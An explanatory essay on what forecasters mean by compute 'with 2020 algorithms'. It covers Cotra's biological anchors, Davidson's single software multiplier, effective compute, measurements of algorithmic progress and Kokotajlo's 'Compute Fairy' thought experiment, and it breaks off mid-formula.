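# What "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" means in AI forecasting

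## What is a FLOP "with 2020 algorithms", and why do forecasters count in it?

A FLOP "with 2020 algorithms" is a unit that lets AI forecasters measure the effects of bigger computers and better methods on a single scale. When forecasters write that some future AI would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms (1e36 is a 1 followed by 36 zeros), they mean that researchers using only 2020 methods would need that much computation to train it. Ajeya Cotra built a widely read forecast around such a figure in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Tom Davidson kept the unit in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on how fast AI might advance, and other forecasters use the same method with a different base year.

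### Compute, scaling and better methods

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures hardware speed. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and they acquire their abilities through training. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training for lay readers as trial and error on a huge scale, in which the network repeatedly makes a guess and the training program compares it with the right answer and nudges the parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. It was about 1e23 FLOP for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Training compute at the frontier has since grown about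 fivefold a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. People usually compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 1e36 is thirteen OOMs more than 1e23.

The total matters because performance follows it with some regularity. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, and it relates a model's error to its compute, its size or its data. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from 2023, uses one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

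$$L = E + AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. The central estimates are $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. If compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$ and the developer splits it optimally between them, the reducible loss, which is the part above $E$, falls as compute to the power −0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, and halving that loss takes about ninety times the compute.

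Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Examples include the field's switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, and better filtering of training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress", because much of the gain may come from data rather than from algorithms in the narrow sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure this progress, as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability or as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute. The forecasts need the first measure because it is the only one expressed in FLOP.

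### The forecasting calculation

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford the compute to train a transformative model. In a 2022 guide to her report, Epoch AI gave reasons for estimating this date from compute. Many techniques that succeeded in the deep-learning era were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute. Compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Compute is also fairly easy to count, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units.

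Each better method lowers the compute requirement, so a forecaster who wants to estimate the requirement for 2035 seems to need a description of the methods of 2035. Counting in 2020 FLOP avoids this problem. The forecaster estimates the requirement once, for methods that already exist, and uses a single growing number to represent everything researchers invent afterwards.

Written out, the calculation has three parts. $T$ is the requirement: the compute that 2020 methods would need. $M_t$ is the compute multiplier for year $t$, the factor by which better methods have cut the bill since 2020. $C_t$ is the physical compute that a developer can buy for one training run in year $t$, which is the budget in dollars times the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

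$$\frac{T}{M_t} \le C_t, \quad\text{or equally}\quad M_t \times C_t \ge T.$$

Epoch AI's interactive model applies the test in its second form, with 2023 as the base year. It uses "physical FLOP" for $C_t$ and "effective FLOP" for the product $M_t \times C_t$. Its inputs for 2023 were a cost of $61 million for the largest training run and a price of one dollar per 4e17 FLOP, which give about 2.4e25 physical FLOP. Davidson's median requirement was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Meeting that requirement at the 2023 price would cost the following for some round values of the multiplier.

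| Compute multiplier | Physical FLOP needed | Cost at 4e17 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e36 | $2.5 million trillion |
| 1,000 | 1e33 | $2,500 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1e30 | $2.5 trillion |

With no progress in methods, the cost is close to the "million trillion dollars" that Karnofsky gave as a ballpark in his summary of Cotra's forecast. Even with a thousandfold improvement in methods, it is about twenty times the world's annual output. Cheaper chips would also lower the cost. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, and a decade at that pace would divide every cost in the table by about 54. The $2.5 trillion run would then cost less than $50 billion.

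Real forecasts use probability distributions instead of the single numbers in this example. Cotra's median requirement is about 1e28 FLOP on the hypothesis that training takes roughly as much computation as a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and about 1e41 on the hypothesis that it takes as much as all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She weighted and combined these two hypotheses with four others. Epoch AI's tool repeatedly draws a random value for each input. The probability for a given year is the share of draws in which effective FLOP exceed the requirement.

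Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest run by multiplying software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Doubling the quality of the methods therefore counts exactly as much as doubling the number of operations, and the growth rates of the three factors add. Most of the unit's appeal is that it puts better ideas, better chips and bigger budgets on the same scale, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). But the factors are interchangeable only if better methods do nothing except save compute.

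Effective FLOP can also serve as a scale of AI ability. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) at 1e32 effective FLOP and all of them at 1e36. More recent forecasters still use it this way. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also has an effective-compute requirement, but derives it from the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, instead of from the brain as earlier forecasts did.

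### The unit defined

Let $C_{2020}(p)$ be the smallest training compute at which 2020 methods reach performance $p$. The word "smallest" is there because anyone can reach $p$ wastefully. Now suppose that a newer run performs $C$ physical FLOP and reaches performance $p$. Its effective compute, in 2020 FLOP, is $C_{2020}(p)$, and its compute multiplier is

$$M = \frac{C_{2020}(p)}{C}.$$

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes Epoch's researchers, who define effective compute in words as the increase in scale that would match a given performance "absent innovation".

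Davidson illustrates the idea by supposing that one FLOP with 2025 methods is worth ten with 2020 methods. A run of 1e25 physical FLOP in 2025 then counts as 1e26 in 2020 FLOP, because 2020 methods would have needed 1e26 to do as well. Forecasters can instead divide the requirement by ten, so a requirement of 1e36 in 2020 FLOP becomes 1e35 physical FLOP for a developer with 2025 methods.

If the scaling curve from Hoffmann and colleagues stands in for the older methods, a new method has a multiplier of ten when its reducible loss in an experiment is about 30 percent lower at equal compute. The older methods would need ten times as much compute to get the same reduction.

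To apply the definition to an existing model, researchers test the model and then estimate how much compute 2020 algorithms would have needed to match its performance. Forecasters can't measure the performance of a model that hasn't been trained, so they work in the other direction. They take a multiplier from past trends, multiply it by the physical compute on sale in some future year, and infer from the product that the run will reach transformative performance. That inference is sound only if the multiplier measured on past models also holds for the future one.

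### A cost that nobody pays

In Davidson's example, the chips physically execute 1e25 operations. The 1e26 base-year FLOP are an estimate of how many operations the developer would have needed to get the same result with base-year algorithms, which it did not use.

Experiments can measure part of the counterfactual. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition models from successive years until each one matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and found that the best model of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had. Both figures count operations that computers actually performed. But the study measured how much compute newer methods need to reach an old level of performance. To find a current model's effective compute, researchers would have to train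 with old methods until they matched the new model, which takes more compute the better the new model is.

Nobody at the frontier scales up models using old algorithms. As Epoch AI's newsletter points out, records of existing models therefore cannot show what would have happened if someone had scaled up GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, tenfold with the techniques of its time. Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress still rely on these records, so they range widely, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The newsletter's author guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

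A base-year FLOP is similar to a constant dollar. Epoch AI, for example, states its figure for chip performance in constant 2025 dollars so that inflation does not distort the trend. To convert between years, statisticians price a fixed basket of goods in both years and use the ratio of the two totals. For a base-year FLOP, the basket corresponds to the reference performance (the task and the score at which the two sets of methods are to be equal), the price corresponds to the compute needed to reach it, and the ratio is $M$. A different basket gives a different rate of inflation, and a different reference performance can give a different multiplier. The comparison fails for a level of performance that no model reached until 2025. Nobody could observe how much compute it required in 2020, just as nobody could observe the price of a smartphone in 1960, so the forecaster has to estimate the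 amount, assuming that some amount would have been enough.

### What the number has to come with

A figure in 2020 FLOP has a definite meaning only if the forecaster specifies the methods, the performance and the scale. Even the base year can be unclear. The text of Epoch AI's interactive model gives 2023 as the base year, but the formula in its appendix starts the multiplier at 1 in 2022. At the median growth rate that the appendix implies, that one-year difference changes the multiplier by a factor of about 2.3.

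Ege Erdil, who studied progress in computer vision, found that the estimated pace can vary by around a factor of ten, depending on whether the analyst picks an easy or a difficult performance threshold.

Readers need to know the size of the runs behind a multiplier to tell how far the forecaster has extrapolated it. The methods and the performance already fix $C_{2020}(p)$, but forecasters can't measure it directly, so they take a multiplier from smaller runs and apply it to larger ones. That multiplier may not hold at the larger scale, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the gain from newer methods depends strongly on how much compute the run uses.

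## What do the forecasts hold fixed when they say "2020 algorithms"?

Suppose that AI researchers in 2020 had received a computer a trillion times more powerful than any they had used. They could have reused the recipe for GPT-3 with a far larger model and far more training text. They could also have spent a few years designing a better AI system for a computer that large, or used the computer to search for a design. The value of $C_{2020}(p)$, the smallest compute at which 2020 methods reach performance $p$, depends on which of these options the forecaster allows. Allowing more options can only lower the value, because the researchers may find a method that needs less compute.

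### Cotra's definition

Cotra's requirement is the computation needed to train a transformative model "using only current knowledge" (quoted from the first part of her report in the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, 2021). This is a looser constraint than fixing the algorithms. When Cotra judges whether a route would work, she gives researchers about two to five years to design a new architecture, or even a new optimization technique (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training). So the methods in the final run needn't have existed in 2020, provided that people with 2020 knowledge could have devised them within a few years.

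She also assumes the researchers have whatever data and environments they need (environments are games, simulations and other settings used to train a model). In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she acknowledged that a real developer might afford the compute and still lack these. Her figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it.

Cotra also defines the target relative to the world of 2020. It is a model that, if released then, would have made economic growth about ten times faster, so that the economy would have doubled by around 2024.

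### Where the year enters the calculation

Three of Cotra's six hypotheses assume that a transformative model would be a neural network of roughly brain-like size. For these she calculates the requirement as

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. $H$ is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Each stretch of that length counts as one data point. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points that a model of that size needs.

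Cotra's central value for $F$ is 1e16, ten times her estimate for the human brain. She told Filan that she subtracted about one order of magnitude because a transformative model doesn't have to do everything a brain does, then added a couple because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. She set $P$ at about 3e14 by assuming that the ratio of operations to parameters would resemble that of the largest networks of the day. She based her central value for $\alpha$, about 0.8, on machine-learning theory and scaling research from 2020. The horizon $H$ was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

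The forecast therefore depends on the year 2020 through the adjustment for human design, the parameter ratio and the fitted data curve. Its starting point isn't tied to any year. In the interview Cotra called the method "kind of timeless", because anybody from about 1950 onwards could have made the basic argument about the brain's computing power. Someone who made the estimate in 1960 might have centred it where Cotra did, even though she would assume that better algorithms had since reduced the compute required by one to three OOMs.

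Cotra addressed this in two ways. She compared current technology with its natural counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, because the same comparison would have come out worse in 1960. She also made the distribution for model size so wide that shifting it by ten years of algorithmic progress would leave most of it where it was. Even so, she said, she couldn't have determined in 2010 whether the model should be half an order of magnitude larger than the brain or a full one. That difference matters because a larger model performs more operations on each data point and also needs more data points, so she estimated that one extra order of magnitude in model size adds about two orders of magnitude to training compute. The date attached to her unit is therefore deliberately approximate, to within about a decade.

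### Six requirements and six exchange rates

The three neural-network hypotheses differ only in the horizon, which has a median of about 32 seconds in one, nine hours in another and one year in the third. The totals for the lifetime and evolution hypotheses come directly from the computation that brains have done. The genome hypothesis assumes brain-like computation but only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra gave each of the six hypotheses its own probability, its own rate of progress and its own limit on how far progress could go.

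| Hypothesis | Probability | Median requirement (2020 FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Maximum improvement by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

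The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that none of the six amounts would be enough. The median of the combined distribution is about 1e35 FLOP.

Because the halving times differ between hypotheses, Cotra's model has no single conversion between 2020 FLOP and later FLOP. After ten years of progress, ignoring the caps that gradually slow the improvement, one physical FLOP is equivalent to about 7 2020 FLOP on the lifetime hypothesis, 10 on the short-horizon and genome hypotheses, and 32 on the other three. A developer who then runs 1e30 physical FLOP has used 7e30, 1e31 or 3.2e31 2020 FLOP. Which figure is right depends on how hard transformative AI is to train, which no measurement of the run itself could settle.

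This causes no trouble in her calculation, because she applies the affordability test to each hypothesis separately, with its own requirement and multiplier, and then combines the answers according to the probabilities. But the requirements do move relative to one another. In 2020 the evolution median is 13 OOMs above the lifetime median. If every hypothesis reaches its cap, the evolution median falls to about 1e36 and the lifetime median to about 1e26, which leaves them only ten OOMs apart.

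Cotra used different rates because a route that already seems to need little compute is probably closer to its maximum efficiency, and so has less room to improve. That is a sensible guess, but there was little evidence for the numbers. She told Filan that she had "just basically made up" the points at which algorithmic progress would run out. She also thought that forecasters knew less about algorithmic progress than about hardware prices or willingness to spend.

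The halving times leave out progress in training long-horizon skills with short-horizon feedback. Cotra listed several tactics that might make this possible. If one worked well enough to turn a medium-horizon problem into a short-horizon one, the median requirement would fall from 3e34 to 1e31 FLOP, a factor of 3,000. She wrote that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more probable over time, but the published version keeps the proportions between the hypotheses fixed, so it doesn't count such an advance as progress.

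### Davidson's single rate

Davidson used Cotra's distribution of compute requirements but replaced her six exchange rates with one. In his framework, every form of algorithmic progress raises the same software multiplier. *GATE*, a later model from Epoch AI, also uses Cotra's method to set its compute requirement, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Cotra needed only the date at which one kind of system becomes affordable, but Davidson was studying how long the world would take to get from AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. He wanted a single exchange rate because he had to place both systems on one scale. With six rates, the time needed to cross the four OOMs between them would depend on which hypothesis was true.

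This simplification applies one multiplier to everything, so the lifetime and evolution medians always stay 13 OOMs apart and the whole distribution shifts down without changing shape. A single rate can't represent Cotra's view that the routes requiring the most compute had the most room for improvement.

Davidson words the counterfactual a little more explicitly than Cotra does. He supposes that experts in 2020 receive the new quantity of compute, experiment with it for about two to five years, and design a training run. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough, and that developers reach the goal by improving and scaling current approaches, without discovering a new paradigm. Like Cotra, he leaves data and environments out of the calculation.

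His median is 1e36 FLOP, one order of magnitude above Cotra's, although he says he used the same distribution. His target is also more demanding, since it requires AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, while Cotra's requires only a transformative effect on the economy.

The base year is not always 2020. Davidson's report gives the requirement in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while the results page of his computer model gives the same median, about 1e36 FLOP, "using 2022 algorithms". If the unit means what it appears to mean, the 2022 figure should be lower. Davidson estimated that software efficiency doubles roughly once a year, which would make 2022 algorithms about four times as efficient as 2020 ones, so 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would equal about 2.5e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. At Cotra's slower rates, the figure would fall by a factor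 of only 1.5 to 2.

Either correction is tiny compared with the uncertainty in Cotra's distribution, which she told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The unchanged number is still informative because it fits what she said about timelessness. Most of the estimate comes from the brain, which did not change between 2020 and 2022.

The base year matters more when readers compare forecasters. In the discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, its author centres his distribution for transformative AI on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three OOMs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, that is 8e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The conversion closes just under one of the four OOMs between his figure and Davidson's. The remaining three or so are a real disagreement about how hard the problem is. He got his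 figure by shifting an earlier distribution down a few OOMs, because he considered it an upper bound.

### Recipes, knowledge or search

People who talk about 2020 algorithms can have any of three things in mind. Under a *recipe* reading, the forecaster freezes the training procedures that existed in 2020 and changes only their scale. Under a *knowledge* reading, the forecaster freezes what researchers understood in 2020 and lets them spend some years adapting it to a huge amount of compute. Under a *search* reading, 2020 methods include whatever an automated search that people could have programmed in 2020 would turn up. Since each wider reading leaves the narrower options open,

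$$C_{\text{search}}(p) \le C_{\text{knowledge}}(p) \le C_{\text{recipe}}(p).$$

The recipe reading is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can take old code and run it at a larger scale. Some restatements of Cotra's work suggest this reading. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her inputs with forecasts from a tournament, describes her quantity as the compute for a model that uses "machine learning architectures available in 2020". That is narrower than her own description, which allows researchers to design new architectures.

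Fixing the training recipe still leaves open how model size and data should grow with compute. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a set of rough calculations about matching human abilities, includes a 2022 warning that its scaling analysis was already out of date. Newer models such as Chinchilla seemed to do best when developers spent extra compute on more data instead of a larger model. Strictly, that is a new recipe, but it could also count as the 2020 recipe with one setting corrected, on the assumption that any competent team with a very large computer would find the correction.

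Cotra's and Davidson's definitions both fit the knowledge reading, but years of work produce new knowledge. Two to five years from 2020 is between 2022 and 2025, and real researchers also improved their methods during that time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the main training stage of two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. Among the innovations that took significant resources, that amount has doubled every year. Experts who suddenly had an enormous computer could have run any of those experiments right away, and would presumably have found some of the same improvements.

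This risks counting progress twice. The experts' discoveries lower the requirement $T$, and the forecaster then divides $T$ by a multiplier $M_t$, which starts from 1 in 2020 and includes many of the same discoveries. Two to five years of progress is a factor of 4 to 32 at one doubling a year, or about 1.5 to 6 at Cotra's rates. The true overlap is probably smaller, since the imaginary experts would have to spend much of their time on problems of scale that nobody in the real world has met. Any overlap makes the physical compute needed in a later year look smaller than it is.

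Forecasters could avoid the overlap by measuring the requirement and the multiplier under the same reading, but in practice they have mixed readings. Cotra's requirement allows for years of adaptation, whereas her main evidence on progress was a study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition models from successive years. Those models were finished recipes, and nobody spent a few more years improving the old ones before the comparison.

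The search reading almost removes the restriction to 2020 algorithms. Kokotajlo points out that people can "obviously" get transformative AI with unlimited compute, since they can always search for the right architecture. On this view, people could have found nearly every later invention using 2020 methods and enough compute, and the only question is whether the amount needed was large or absurdly large.

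It also raises an accounting problem. Cotra excludes preparatory experiments from her total, but in the evolution hypothesis she counts the whole search as the training run. Suppose the experts use their free years to run an automated search, find an excellent learning algorithm, and then train one model with it. The requirement could be small if the search counts as preparation, but close to evolution's total computation if it counts as training.

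Cotra's six hypotheses don't all fit one reading of "2020 algorithms". The neural-network hypotheses scale up 2020 architectures on training problems that researchers still have to design. The genome hypothesis, on one interpretation, needs an architecture unlike any in use, and Cotra was "quite skeptical" that researchers could produce it within the time allowed. The evolution hypothesis involves a search modeled on natural evolution. She combined them because she wanted the workable route that needed the least compute, which was reasonable for her purpose. Her median is therefore not an estimate of the compute needed to train a gigantic GPT-3.

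### Which later techniques were 2020 algorithms?

Three advances made after 2020 show how much the choice of reading matters. Chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022, gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning goes further by having the model write long solutions and rewarding the correct ones. Better data includes more strictly filtered web pages and text that experts or other models write for training.

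| Advance | 2020 recipes | 2020 knowledge plus 2–5 years | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Yes in training, no in use | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | The idea, but perhaps not the know-how | Probably, at an unknown price |
| Better data | No | Partly granted from the start | Only what computers can select or generate |

Chain-of-thought prompting is hard to classify when a forecast fixes the 2020 recipe, because it doesn't change the training run. It uses extra compute when the model answers questions. A forecaster who judges the recipe by the best performance anyone could ever get from the finished model would give the technique a multiplier of 1, since it was available from the start. A forecaster who judges the model as people used it in 2020 would count the technique as algorithmic progress, since it raises performance with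 no extra training compute.

Under the knowledge reading, there is little doubt that step-by-step reasoning counts as a 2020 algorithm, because Cotra described the main idea in July 2020. She noted that people often reach complicated decisions through a series of short verbal steps, and that researchers might train models to carry out such steps and then combine them into a long chain of deduction or a large tree of possibilities.

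She also described most of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Once a model had produced a good answer by this slow process, researchers could train it to give that answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. She compared this with expert iteration, an existing algorithm, and with the training of the game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero. For computer code, she suggested rewards based on whether a program runs without errors and passes its tests. For longer work, she imagined a model that tries to prove a theorem and gets feedback on the result.

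But Cotra also wrote that researchers would need a lot of infrastructure and know-how to exploit such tactics fully. She found it more plausible that the tactics would cut the effective horizon to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her allowance of two to five years ends by 2025, so by her account people in 2020 had the idea but might not have had time to make full use of it.

The classification matters a lot in her model because these horizon-shortening tactics could lower the median from 3e34 to 1e31 FLOP. A forecaster who counts them as 2020 knowledge should already have put more weight on short horizons. Counting them as later progress means that progress must cut the compute requirement by a factor of up to 3,000, which would take about 23 years if the requirement halves every two years.

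Cotra assumes that the experts have whatever data they need. If that includes excellent data, later improvements in data don't lower the compute requirement any further. But the usual estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from data, which Epoch AI suspects make up much of the total, so a forecaster who combines those estimates with Cotra's requirement counts the gains twice. This double counting doesn't occur if Cotra meant only that the experts have enough data, without assuming anything about its quality. Her text doesn't make clear which she meant.

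Search helps with only some kinds of data. A large computer can filter existing text, and it can generate new games, proofs and programs and check whether they work. It can't compute what happened after 2020 or recover the unwritten experience of surgeons and lawyers, so somebody would have had to collect that data.

### A trillion times more compute in 2016

To make the counterfactual vivid enough for people to have an opinion about it, Kokotajlo wrote a story in which a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep-learning boom goes ahead on the new machines. In reality, DeepMind used about 1e23 FLOP on AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, and OpenAI used about the same on GPT-3. In the story, each company uses 1e35. Ordinary research projects go from 1e20 FLOP to 1e32, and students have a trillion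 times more compute on their laptops.

He asks what these people could build, and then how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020. He uses the second question as a practical substitute for asking whether transformative AI would require 1e35 FLOP or less with 2020 algorithms. To keep the two equivalent, he tells readers to ignore certain side effects of having such fast computers, such as the chance that nobody might have bothered to develop modern ways of splitting work across many chips. He wants readers to assume that the ideas of 2020 still arrive on schedule, even though the history behind them would have changed. The researchers also have almost five years to get used to the machines, so the set-up as a whole follows the knowledge reading, although not all of his five candidate projects stay within it.

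The first, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar enlarged by seven orders of magnitude to the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo estimates that it would need at most 1e30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft, and about 1e34 to practise as thoroughly on all 30,000 games in the Steam library. The developers then also train it to predict text, images and video, and let billions of people talk to it online. This is close to the recipe reading because it requires little invention, but it depends on a brain-sized model transferring what it learns in one game to the next.

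Amp(GPT-7) also starts with a recipe, a transformer with 1e17 parameters trained on the world's text, audio and video using 1e34 FLOP. The public then writes a library of prompts that make the model perform particular jobs, such as breaking a vague question into concrete ones or scoring the accuracy of a text. Developers combine these jobs into large "bureaucracies", in which many calls to the model split up a task, do the parts and assemble the result. That stage relies on 2020 knowledge and a lot of adaptation. Finally, developers search for better bureaucracies by running 50,000 of them for 100 million calls each, copying the most successful with variations, and repeating this for 50,000 generations, which takes about 1e35 FLOP.

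Crystal Nights relies entirely on search. The developers build a planet-sized virtual world and let intelligence evolve in it. Cotra's estimate for natural evolution was 1e41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting the simulation with large-brained land animals, which might save one or two OOMs. He also suggests reducing the energy that big brains need, raising the mutation rate, and adding monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle.

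Skunkworks applies known search methods to engineering. NASA has flown antennas that an evolutionary program designed. On the faster machines, engineers could use a million times more compute to simulate a rocket engine in much more detail, and test a thousand variants of the design over a thousand generations. This needs only 2020 knowledge about simulation and search. The search is for better engines or molecules, not better AI, and Kokotajlo is "not sure" that the result would be a big deal.

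For Neuromorph, researchers scan a human brain and build a simulation that resembles the scan, filling in missing parts with plausible random detail. With a standard neuron model, simulating a year takes about 1e25 FLOP. The first attempt would probably produce gibberish, so the researchers adjust the simulation and try again, with 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations. The neuron model was already known in 2020, but the search has to make up for what neuroscientists don't yet understand.

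Kokotajlo put the probability of transformative AI in this scenario at 90 percent. His own reasoning pointed to 99 percent, but he lowered it out of caution and respect for people who disagreed. He couldn't describe a reasonably plausible way for all five projects to fail, except that intelligence might require some special structure that only an even larger blind search could find. Cotra's median of about 1e35 FLOP implies 50 percent for the same question.

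A reviewer of the essay liked the question but found the projects unconvincing. The reviewer objected that they describe what goes into the computer and leave the reader to assume that the output will be impressive. With GPT-3's budget, developers could have run a smaller version of the last stage of Amp, with around 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run. Nobody had done so, and the essay doesn't explain why 50,000 generations would succeed where 1,600 would not. Kokotajlo conceded that he could have argued more for the outcomes. He said he had been short of space and wary of publishing persuasive designs for powerful AI. The objection is a strong argument against going as high as 99 percent, but it gives less support to any particular lower number, because the reviewer doesn't show that the projects would fail either.

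The gap between 90 and 50 percent is partly a disagreement about what counts. Someone who held to the recipe reading would consider only OmegaStar and the initial training of GPT-7, and so would have fewer chances of success to add up. If Skunkworks transformed the economy, the answer to Kokotajlo's question would be yes, even though nobody would have trained the single transformative model whose training compute Cotra was estimating. Cotra does accept evolutionary search, the method in Crystal Nights, as a 2020 method, but the two forecasters disagree by a factor of a million about how much compute it would take.

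## Equal performance on which task, and at what level?

Even if forecasters agree on what counts as a 2020 algorithm, they need to choose a test and a score before they can state a compute multiplier. The multiplier is $M(p) = C_{\text{old}}(p)/C_{\text{new}}(p)$, where $C_{\text{old}}(p)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(p)$ are the least compute that older and newer methods need to reach performance $p$, and it can be different for every $p$. It can also differ between tests. A new method may make a model much better at algebra but no better at translation, so the multiplier would be large on an algebra test and 1 on a translation test.

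### Matching an old image classifier

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1 percent of the time. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

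Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute. That is close to the question Cotra and Davidson ask, but Hernandez and Brown dropped it because nobody could observe the answer. They instead defined effective compute as the compute needed to scale up the 2012 models with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

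Small details change even this fairly clean measurement. AlexNet made 90 passes through the images but had already reached 78.8 percent after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the newer networks' learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. That often made the networks look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy. Developers normally tune a network for its best final score, not for how quickly it matches an older network's score.

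The rate of progress seemed to depend much more on the task than on the level of performance. In translation, a 2017 transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, which means the compute needed halved every six months. In image recognition, the compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network than AlexNet, halved every 17 months. Hernandez and Brown were surprised that this was so close to the rate for AlexNet's accuracy.

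Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried a wider range of performance levels. Their measure is stricter because it counts only the network's first guess. AlexNet scores about 63 percent on it. The last column below converts their halving times into yearly multipliers.

| Accuracy to reach | Compute halves every | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9 |
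| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 |

A 250,000-fold gain in image recognition efficiency in one year is not credible. Presumably only a few recent networks had reached 88 percent, so a modest saving over a few weeks was converted into an absurd annual rate. But there is a real reason why the estimated gains from better methods are larger for harder targets. Old networks can soon reach an easy target with extra compute, so little of the progress is attributed to better methods. Nearly all of it is attributed to them when the target is hard, because early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to reach it.

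Even at 60 percent, the halving time is only half of what Hernandez and Brown found at a similar level. One likely reason is that the two studies measured the performance of older models differently. Erdil and Besiroglu used results from the original publications and left out later re-implementations, which can benefit from newer software. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet with modern code, and acknowledged that their version probably started from better initial parameter values than the original did.

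### Taking the threshold out

To avoid choosing a threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one statistical model to all the networks at once and calculated the rate from its parameters. They got a halving time of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

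$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}.$$

$Y$ is the model's publication date, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which better methods stretch each parameter and each piece of text. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the multiplier and the halving time are

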